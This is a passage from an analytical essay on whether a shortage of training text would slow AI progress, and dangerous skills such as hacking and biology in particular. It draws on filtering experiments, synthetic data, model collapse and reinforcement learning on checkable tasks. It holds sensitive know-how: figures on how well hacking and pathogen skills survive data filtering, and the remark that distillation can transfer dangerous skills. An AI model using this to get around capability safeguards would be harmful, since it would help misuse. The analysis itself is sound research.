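Commercial developers have also begun to filter training data, which provides evidence from models hundreds of times larger. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks used to develop the model, but kept general coding. It also trained a version without these cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*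 (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

Without the cuts, Moonshot would have gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or 17%. Points are harder to gain near the top of a test, and the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index accounts for this. On that curve, the cuts reduced the gain by about 27%. By either measure, the model kept most of its improvement in hacking after losing the material on the subject.

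Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's hacking skill had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security content mixed into general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both, so its experiment can't separate the effect of losing the text from the effect of losing the exercises, which a developer facing a text shortage would still have.

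The cuts also came late in training. Constantin describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's models were trained from the start on data with medical content filtered out.

There is also evidence that training on general code doesn't always improve hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compares models with the same starting point but different later training. Further training on code made some of them substantially worse at hacking contests and others clearly better, depending on whether the material taught security reasoning. Adding examples of exploits to one open model's training raised its coverage from 13% to 19% on a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks. Security material therefore still matters for hacking, even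 if a model can learn much of the skill without it.

Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, is a weaker case. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Reflection excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack methods from the training data. Beam still performed about as well as comparable open models on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the only expert-level one.

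Reflection published no results for an unfiltered Beam, so we don't know how many more challenges the excluded material would have helped it solve. It is also unclear how much the company removed. The report describes safety filtering in pretraining for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but no biology filter, and it leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, about twice the typical expert's score. That was the highest score of 13 models, although four others were within a point of it. We would expect such a score from a model trained on the relevant biology, but without a filtered version to compare, it's only a hint that Beam was.

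### Knowledge-heavy and practice-heavy fields compared

The losses in medicine and biology look much larger than the loss in hacking, but the experiments differed in more than the field.

| Removed material | When developers removed it | What the test supplied | Loss in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text (Rathi and Radford) | Before pretraining | The question and possible answers | Nearly everything above chance |
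| Biothreat text (O'Brien and colleagues) | Before pretraining | The question, with answers rated separately | Everything above chance |
| Viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Before pretraining | The protein sequence | 64% of the improvement from scale |
| Security text and exercises (Constantin) | Apparently after the base model's pretraining | Source code, a hint and the program | 17% of the improvement over Kimi K3 |

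The facts a test supplies may matter as much as its subject. Moonshot's test gave the model most of the facts it needed about the program and measured what it could do with them, while the biothreat test measured what the model remembered. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the facts, their filtered models also did well. A closed-book hacking test, such as one on the history of known flaws in a program, might also show a heavy loss.

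These results are good evidence that a model's memory for a field's facts depends on that field's text. The evidence that hacking skill depends much less on security text is weaker, because it comes from one company's test of a model that had probably already read about hacking. A proper comparison would remove security and biology text from the same model's pretraining data, then test the model in both fields with and without the facts supplied.

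### The argument that dangerous skills would slow more

A data shortage might hit dangerous skills hardest if abilities learned from text suffer most in fields with little text. The general basis for this argument is the essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, in which the machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra argues that models are good at some tasks and bad at others mainly because their training data are rich in some areas and poor in others.

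Von Werra's main example is programming, where programmers publicly share millions of projects, along with records of their changes and discussions. In mathematics, models improved quickly after AI developers collected far more good material, up to a trillion tokens in one case, some of it synthetic. Science has lagged behind because papers report results but rarely the failed experiments and day-to-day decisions. Von Werra concludes that the remaining hard problems are those where data are "sparse, private, or impossible to verify".

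Much of the material on dangerous skills fits that description. Few people have written detailed accounts of the hardest kinds of attack. Criminals and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep working exploits secret, and some pathogen data are restricted. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that AI performance fell sharply in phases of an attack for which the system had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). A lack of data was not the only problem, since performance also fell when the AI had to manage several processes at once.

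Developers shrink the supply further by excluding dangerous material. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading language model developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none has said precisely what it removed or how it checked the effect.

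On this view, a data shortage holds models back most in the fields with the least text. A developer who runs out of new writing on programming can still reuse an enormous archive and generate exercises with checkable answers, but one who wants a better model of an obscure laboratory procedure may have only a few dozen papers.

OpenAI's recent models have produced major new results in mathematics that no training text contained, so von Werra's thesis is too strong if it means that models can do only what their training data already demonstrate. He writes that with superhuman data, "we would train superhuman models by now," but he makes an exception for work that software can verify. That exception covers the mathematical results. It also covers much of hacking, because software can test whether an exploit works, so his argument is stronger for biology than for cyberoffence.

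### Why a shortage would be gentler than removal

Even for biology, the argument rests partly on confusing a low level of skill with a slow rate of progress. In a shortage, the cut-off laboratory loses only the data that the supplied laboratory would have received. If attackers never publish their exploits, neither laboratory gets them. Similarly, a developer who deletes malware from its training data loses nothing if next year's malware is unavailable. Secrecy and filtering can make models worse at dangerous skills now without increasing how much a shortage would slow their progress.

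Unlike the cut-off laboratory, the supplied laboratory can buy private data, for example by paying virologists or security experts to write down what they know. If such purchases would have driven most of the progress in a field, losing them could slow that progress severely. Whether dangerous capabilities would slow more than general ones therefore depends partly on what developers would have bought, which the removal experiments didn't measure.

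Removal also takes away much more than an end to growth would. Suppose a field's text grows by 10% a year, the most that Villalobos and colleagues assumed for the web. In three years it would be 1.33 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study estimated that the part of the loss due to limited text shrinks roughly as the number of tokens to the power of −0.28. Three years of growth would therefore multiply that part by

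1.33^(−0.28) ≈ 0.92

If the data stopped growing, the model would thus miss an 8% reduction in one part of its prediction error. The exponent comes from general text and could differ for a single field, but the comparison suggests how much removal experiments may overstate the harm of a shortage.

New text can help a model more than its volume suggests when it describes something new. A model trained on a large archive of old security reports may be very good at spotting familiar kinds of flaw, but the archive contains nothing about one that researchers discovered last week. A laboratory cut off from new text would fall behind fastest on recent discoveries like this.

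Models can also learn a lot from small amounts of text, as GPT-2's French and the scattered medical remarks suggest. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very large models could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip past a filter. In their results so far, larger models instead lost more from filtering, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. If a few passages are enough, the existing literature may already contain most of what a future model needs, and running out of new text would matter less.

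Search tools can supply many of the facts that a model didn't learn in training. If a publisher lets a model search its books but not train on them, as in Lorica's example, the model can still find the facts when a user asks. Search helps most with new facts, which an old archive is least likely to contain.

Looking things up only partly replaces knowledge. A model has to know enough to search for the right thing, and a hard problem may depend on hundreds of facts that nobody has collected in one place. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model adds less to what that person can do. Search also won't find an exploit that its discoverer has kept secret or a laboratory trick that nobody has written down.

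## Repeated and synthetic data as substitutes for new text

A developer who can't get new text can train on the old text again or have a model write more. Both methods help some skills more than others, so they affect whether a shortage slows dangerous capabilities more than general ones.

### Repeating the old text

Most early large language models went through their training text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what further passes are worth. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion tokens and another four times on a quarter of that text. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. From such runs they fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

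effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−r/15))

Four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much text without repeats, and 16 passes are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. However many passes are made, the equivalent never exceeds 16 times the original dataset. The rule of thumb that about four passes are nearly as good as new text comes from this study.

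Newer experiments suggest that the number of useful passes depends on the model and how long it trains. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. With more passes the average value of a repeated token falls, and it reaches half a new token at about

passes = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 8 passes at 100, so overtrained models can get more out of repetition. The formula comes from models of at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

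For a fixed amount of text, the best number of training passes is lower for larger models. In Chai and Xiong's tests, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for the cut-off laboratory, which would want to keep enlarging its models while its text stayed the same. Too much repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text it hasn't seen, because it memorises its training text. Of the repeated runs that the researchers could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter did worse.

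Better training settings can prevent some of this harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if computing power were unlimited. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. Performance then kept improving as models got larger, where previously it had got worse. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The best group matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text, and they estimate that unlimited compute would raise this to 5.17 times.

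The largest training sets used to grow 2.4-fold a year, so a 3.75-fold gain would replace about a year and a half of growth. But the laboratory with ample new text could use the same methods. Kim and colleagues estimate that the gain is about the same for larger amounts of text. If so, both laboratories would reach danger thresholds sooner, and the gap between them would remain.

In the same study, eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on mathematics tests when the researchers combined the models' predictions. A single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. This result is encouraging for fields with little text, but mathematics has regular patterns, so repetition may not work as well for a field full of arbitrary facts.

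### Making new text from old

Synthetic text needs to contain something worth learning. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training on abstract sequences, such as strings of matched brackets. It found that, at equal compute, this never beat spending the whole budget on natural text, even when text was scarce and had to be repeated more times.

The simplest way to make useful synthetic text is to have a model rephrase an existing document. A faithful rewrite can't add facts that the document lacks, but it can make a rarely mentioned fact easier to learn, because each rewrite mentions it again. Tramel's lecture describes Active Reading, in which a model turns documents into varied study material such as timelines and memory aids. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this material matched one with 405 billion at recalling obscure facts.

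A second method is to write new text, such as a tutorial, a table or a set of questions and answers, based on an existing source. The information still comes from the source, but the new text can spell out conclusions that the source only implies. A generator can also combine sources. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes a system that recombines concepts from several mathematics documents, whose gains diminish at around 300 billion tokens. Combining two papers may produce an inference that neither contains, but it can't produce new measurements.

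The generator may also invent things. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used a small model to turn documents into questions and answers. Without special training, it gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time. After training that rewarded faithfulness to the source, 96% of its output was faithful. In one test of models trained on this text, the full method was worth 5.2 times as much data as repetition, but only 2.1 times as much without the faithfulness reward.

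Three other groups have run large comparisons of synthetic text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). DatologyAI tested its own product (*BeyondWeb*, 2025). Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different ways to rewrite web pages (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026).

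| Study | Model size | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3 billion parameters | one-third rephrased, two-thirds web | same loss 5–10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 40% synthetic, 60% web | 63.7% on 14 tests, against 56.6% for web text alone |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | half synthetic, half web | average score of 17.2, against 13.8 for the best web text alone |
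| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | 4 billion human tokens and text made from them | 58.6% on nine tests, against 54.5% for repetition |

The gains look real, but some of them probably don't come from the rewriting itself. DatologyAI made its synthetic text from carefully selected pages and compared it with a lightly filtered collection, so better sources explain part of its result. Niklaus and colleagues warn that text in question-and-answer form may help a model with the format of a test as well as its subject. Their synthetic text greatly improved reading comprehension and factual knowledge but lowered scores on tests of everyday common sense, which partly recovered when they added ordinary web pages. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and that only a mixture of the two sped up training.

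The benefit of rephrasing is also limited, because there are only so many ways to say the same thing. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the benefit levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document, where it equalled having 1.48 times as much real text. Expanding each document with explanations of how one part leads to the next raised this to 1.80 times. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Tramel puts the computation needed to generate 1.9 trillion tokens at about 15% of that needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset that includes them.

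### Checked answers and stronger models

A third method is to have a model generate many answers and keep those that pass a check. The check supplies information the model may have lacked. For example, a model can translate a program from Python into C++, and the developer can run both versions and keep the translation only if the results match. Running the code can add a fact that no source contains, such as how an undocumented interface works. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text, cites earlier work in which synthetic data restored the usual gains from more data when such a check was available.

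A check that only compares an answer with a document can't add facts in this way. It can show that the answer agrees with the document, but the document may be wrong or incomplete. Reward-based training also uses checks, but applies them while the model attempts tasks.

Distillation, the fourth method, trains one model (the student) on the output of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student's information comes from what the teacher learned from its own text and practice, which can include facts missing from the documents held by the student's developer.

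Distillation can help a developer catch up with a better-supplied rival, and it can transfer dangerous skills as well as harmless ones. A laboratory that already has the best model has no stronger teacher, but it can combine several of its own models. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues trained one small model on text from a group of eight. The student kept 83% of the group's advantage in loss. This made better use of the original text but added no new facts.

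Many synthetic textbooks are a form of distillation, since the model that generates them is given only a topic and no source text. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on such textbooks predicted many kinds of human text notably worse than models trained on web pages. The textbooks omit whatever the generator did not retain from its training data, as well as anything nobody prompted it to cover.

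### Model collapse

When models train on text that earlier models wrote, quality can decline with each generation, a problem researchers call model collapse. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). In the purest case, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Rare material disappears first, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

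A simple calculation shows why rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a training set of 1,000 mentions a certain fact. A model trained on the set writes 1,000 new documents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and in that case the next model cannot learn the fact. If every generation repeats this process, the chance that the fact has disappeared is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Much specialised knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, is rare in this sense.

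Keeping the original 1,000 documents in every training set prevents this loss, because each new model can still learn the fact from its source. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic text accumulated alongside human text instead of replacing it. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, a model trained on a mixture of real text and its teacher's output outperformed the teacher, which was the same size.

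Other researchers are less confident that mixing is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persisted despite mixing, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares of human data may not be enough, and the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. Mixing often won't prevent collapse if the term means any loss of quality compared with training on human text alone, but there is much better evidence that enough human text prevents collapse in the sense of errors growing without limit.

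Model performance depends on both the share of synthetic text in the training data and the number of generations. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance with 10–20% synthetic text over one to three generations, and that they got worse faster as the share rose. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rephrased text worked best, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results at 60–80%. This difference may be because Kang's group measured prediction of varied human text and Niklaus's group measured test scores. Neither group tested many generations.

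The cut-off laboratory would have its archive of human text, so it could probably avoid severe collapse. But limiting the synthetic share would also limit how much text it could add. If it had 300 trillion human tokens and kept synthetic text to 30%, its training set could grow to about 430 trillion tokens, which is only five months of growth at the historical rate. If it also trained on the human text four times and kept the same 30% share, the total would be about 1,700 trillion, or two years of growth. The repeated and synthetic tokens would be somewhat less useful than new human text.

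### A programming manual and a laboratory protocol

Suppose a model writes 1,000 exercises with answers from a programming manual, and another 1,000 from a laboratory protocol for growing yeast. In both sets, 70% of the answers are right. (These numbers are invented.)

The developer can run all the programming answers against tests. If the tests classify 95% of answers correctly, 665 right answers and 15 wrong ones pass, so the share of errors falls from 30% to 2%. Testing may also reveal something the manual doesn't mention, such as a command that fails when a file is empty. But a program can pass its tests and still be insecure.

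The laboratory exercises are harder to check. Suppose half of them ask for something the protocol states, such as the right temperature. A second model can compare these answers with the protocol. Yu and Xiong trained a model for this kind of comparison that was right 95% of the time. At that accuracy, about 333 right answers and 8 wrong ones would pass this check.

The other 500 exercises are about what happens when something goes wrong, for example if the incubator runs five degrees too warm. The protocol doesn't cover this, so the developer can't separate the 350 right answers from the 150 wrong ones. Having several models vote helps little if they all share a misconception. Experiments could check the answers, but 500 two-day experiments would take 1,000 days on one set of equipment, whereas the programs would probably finish within minutes. The exercises that can't be checked are also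 the ones that would teach troubleshooting, so the developer would lose some of the most useful practical material.

### Which skills the substitutes can extend

Repetition and rephrasing can extend any skill that the old text already covers. They could help a model remember both published details in biology and answers to general knowledge questions, but they can't supply the result of an unpublished experiment. Synthetic text based on published results can also draw out connections between them. For persuasion, these methods can produce many versions of an argument, but the text doesn't show which version changes people's minds. Developers might try to find out by testing the versions on simulated audiences.

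Training on generated answers that have been checked improves models at programming, mathematics, much of cyberoffence and the parts of long tasks that software can test. It does little for laboratory work unless someone runs the experiments. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can improve all of these skills, dangerous or general, up to the level of the model being copied, so it mainly benefits developers who are behind.

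The earlier model, which used invented numbers, assumed that the cut-off laboratory had no substitute for new text. Suppose instead that repeated and synthetic text replaced half of the lost growth, which roughly corresponds to each repeated token being worth half a new one. The table shows the delay in reaching a threshold that the supplied laboratory reaches in 12 months. The last column assumes that the substitutes cannot replace any of biology's domain data.

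| Skill | No substitutes | Half of all text growth replaced | Same, but none of biology's domain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberoffence | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Biological know-how | 108 months | 10 months | 28 months |
| Broad benchmark average | 28 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Even imperfect substitutes would greatly shorten the longest delays, though biology would still slow the most. Its delay could be closer to 10 months or to 28, depending on what the missing biology text would have contained. Rephrasing can replace much of the text that restates known results, but not reports of new experiments.

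## Practice on checkable tasks and self-play

Repeated and synthetic text both get more use out of what people have already written. Practice needs much less writing, because a model can learn from a task without a worked solution as long as software can check the result. If practice can keep improving models without new text, a shortage of text would do little to slow progress in skills that software can check, including some dangerous ones.

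### How a model learns from its own attempts

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It starts with a task that has an automatic check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a broken program with a set of tests. The model makes several attempts, which differ because its word choice is partly random. Checking software gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then compares the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the better ones more likely and responses like the worse ones less likely.

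In the common version that Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used, the comparison gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. The two passes together carry as much weight as the six failures. If the model had passed only once, that pass's advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

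The feedback is crude. An attempt thousands of words long yields a single pass or fail, so every step of a passing attempt gets the same credit, including steps that were useless or wrong. On tasks that take hours, each verdict also takes far more time and computation.

### When tasks stop being useful

If all eight attempts pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. The model learns nothing in either case, so the useful tasks are those it solves some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

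1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 90% when p is 25%, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. As a model improves, more of its tasks become too easy, so a developer can have a huge collection of tasks and still run short of useful ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results by permanently dropping any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

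A developer can make very hard tasks more useful for training by paying for more attempts. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of including both successes and failures, but it costs eight times as much as a group of eight. Extra attempts don't help with a task that the model never solves.

Tasks of suitable difficulty can be reused more times than text can. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of practice fixed and varied how many different mathematics problems it contained. Using each problem 25 times did no clear harm, but using each one 100 times did. Ordinary text loses much of its value after roughly four to eight passes, probably because a model rereads the same words, whereas it writes new attempts each time it returns to a problem.

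### Models that set their own tasks

In self-play, a model sets tasks for copies of itself or competes against them. This could relieve a shortage of tasks, since a model can write harder ones as it improves.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to find the true output. The model then has to work out one of the three parts from the others. The reward for writing a puzzle is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise 1 minus the model's success rate, so a puzzle that it solves one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875.

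Two models with 7 billion parameters practised only on such puzzles, yet their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Across mathematics and programming, the method beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems by 1.8 points. Larger models also gained more, with overall scores rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

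The "zero" in the name applies only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from human text in pretraining, and the interpreter supplied the correct answers. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person with nothing but a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language but would never discover the knowledge that programmers have built into real software.

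Wei and colleagues therefore gave a 32-billion-parameter model copies of real software projects. In one role, the model worked out how to run a project's tests, inserted a bug and weakened the tests that would expose it. In the other role, it saw the original versions of those tests and had to repair the program until they all passed. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and by 7.8 points on a harder version, SWE-bench Pro. A copy of the model that practised on human-written bug reports and tests from the same projects improved less.

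The human-made projects mattered a great deal. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes and learned the least. It learned the most when some of its bugs undid changes recorded in a project's history, since these reflect real problems that programmers had worked on. So the system still relied on two outside signals, the test results and the work of the people who wrote the software.

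A later study, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), got much smaller gains. It reimplemented the method with a different model and only 101 starting tasks, and the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 1.4 points. Of the 63 groups of four attempts that the study examined, the model failed every attempt in 47 and passed every attempt in three, which left 13 groups it could learn from. Adding solutions from a stronger model helped, but progress still levelled off at 32.0%. Starting with 1,000 tasks instead of 101 raised that plateau to only 33.3%, below the stronger model's 38.5%.

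A frontier laboratory has no stronger model to learn from, but it might not need one. When Liang and colleagues used a slightly weaker model as the teacher, the student went from solving 195 tasks to solving 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. Models with different strengths can apparently learn from each other.

These systems are small, and leading companies don't publish how well their own self-play works. On the public evidence, self-play reduces the need for people to write tasks, but it hasn't produced the open-ended improvement seen in chess and Go programs. Those programs can practise against themselves indefinitely because the rules determine who won.

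### The cost of further gains

The charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, suggest that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power. Using a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the trained model think for a hundred times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. At the first rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

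Developers could manage such increases at first because they started from very little. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase from there raises total training compute by about a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 indicated that the company had reached that point by July 2025.

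In 2026, general capability rose faster than its earlier trend, although this reasoning alone would imply a slowdown by now. Pretraining also recovered that year, so we can't tell from the record how much of the rise came from practice. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer thinking, because training teaches a model to use the extra time well. That part of the gain needs no new text, but customers pay for the extra thinking every time they use the model.

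Khatri and colleagues found that the gains are at least predictable. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on practice, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), and it closely predicted the second half.

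The curve describes one model practising on a fixed set of problems, so its ceiling should concern a laboratory that has no new tasks. But the laboratory can raise the ceiling without new tasks. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the practice compute.

The researchers measured all this on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The curve therefore predicts how good a model will get at the kind of task it practises, which may be quite different from how good it will get at other tasks.

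### Transfer to other skills

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 3.6 points in the fields the models had practised and fell by 1.5 points in other fields. Results outside the practised fields varied widely, with one model gaining 46 points and another losing 28.

The researchers also ran a better-controlled test, in which they trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in that field and lost 1.8 elsewhere, while the copy trained on programming gained 4.2 and lost 1.1. Across the two studies, practice in either mathematics or programming tended to improve performance in the other, but the gains didn't carry over to law, finance or medicine.

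One of the 14 models, a 7-billion-parameter model from Absolute Zero, gained 30 points in programming and 39 in mathematics but lost 25 on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model did not show this pattern, so neither result supports a firm conclusion.

Studies of larger models also found uneven transfer. Tan and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The models improved only marginally at programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models from different companies the same mathematics practice. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other declined.

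These models are all small by 2026 standards, and most practised in only one or two fields, whereas leading laboratories train models on many at once. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which models excel at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a gap between training and reality persists. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

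In the model with invented numbers, spillover from programming practice cut biology's loss from 90% to 70%. The small-model studies suggest this was optimistic, since medicine was among the fields that gained nothing from practice elsewhere. Frontier models may do better, but their developers haven't published the comparison that would show whether they do.

### Whether practice adds ability

Practice might only draw out what a model already learned from text. If so, the text shortage would eventually limit the gains from practice too, however many tasks a developer had.

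One way to investigate is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its average score on a single attempt is 25.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it would almost certainly solve both. After practice, it might solve the first problem 95% of the time and the second one never. Its average single-attempt score would rise to 47.5%, but it could solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it got.

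Cheng and colleagues often observed this pattern in mathematics, as earlier researchers had. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, one of their models went from solving 3.8% of the puzzles to 9.9% on one attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. They also compared how the model solved 240 questions before and after practice. Afterwards it used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but about 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

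That last figure is weaker evidence of new ability than it may seem, because a strategy that the original model used once in 50 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16. The researchers show mathematically that practice can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies more common. But this may be all that matters for danger. A model that finds a working attack every second time is far more useful to a criminal than one that finds it once in 10,000 attempts, whether or not the ability is new.

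Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control all the model's training data and calculate how likely it was to choose any move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human chess games and then had them practise on puzzles. On easy puzzles, practice mostly reinforced correct moves the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes reinforced correct moves the model had less than a 5% chance of choosing, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

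The same study found that practice works better after more pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of practice, and models pretrained on more games improved faster as practice increased. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics when its practice began at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

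So text and practice are partly complements. A laboratory without new text would keep its pretrained model, and practice would still work as well as before. But in a laboratory that still got new text, practice would become more productive as pretraining improved. The weighted sum used earlier leaves out this extra gain because it treats each input's contribution as separate.

The effect might be modest at the frontier. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. Practice can evidently improve models a lot without better pretraining.

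### The market for tasks and environments

Pretraining text was mostly free, but practice tasks often have to be built. Developers need environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and a grader. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell them. A copy of a website such as a food-delivery service costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of these to train models to use a browser. The total is several million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

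Programming environments are in the highest demand. One public project searched 450,000 code changes submitted to open-source projects for those with a clear description and usable tests, and ended up with 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the total. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed start-ups for their private code.

Expert labour is a larger business. Doctors, lawyers and bankers write tasks, solutions and marking guides, usually through intermediaries. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of one intermediary, Surge, at close to $1 billion. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that AI laboratories spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. Both sets of figures are estimates by observers, since the companies publish little.

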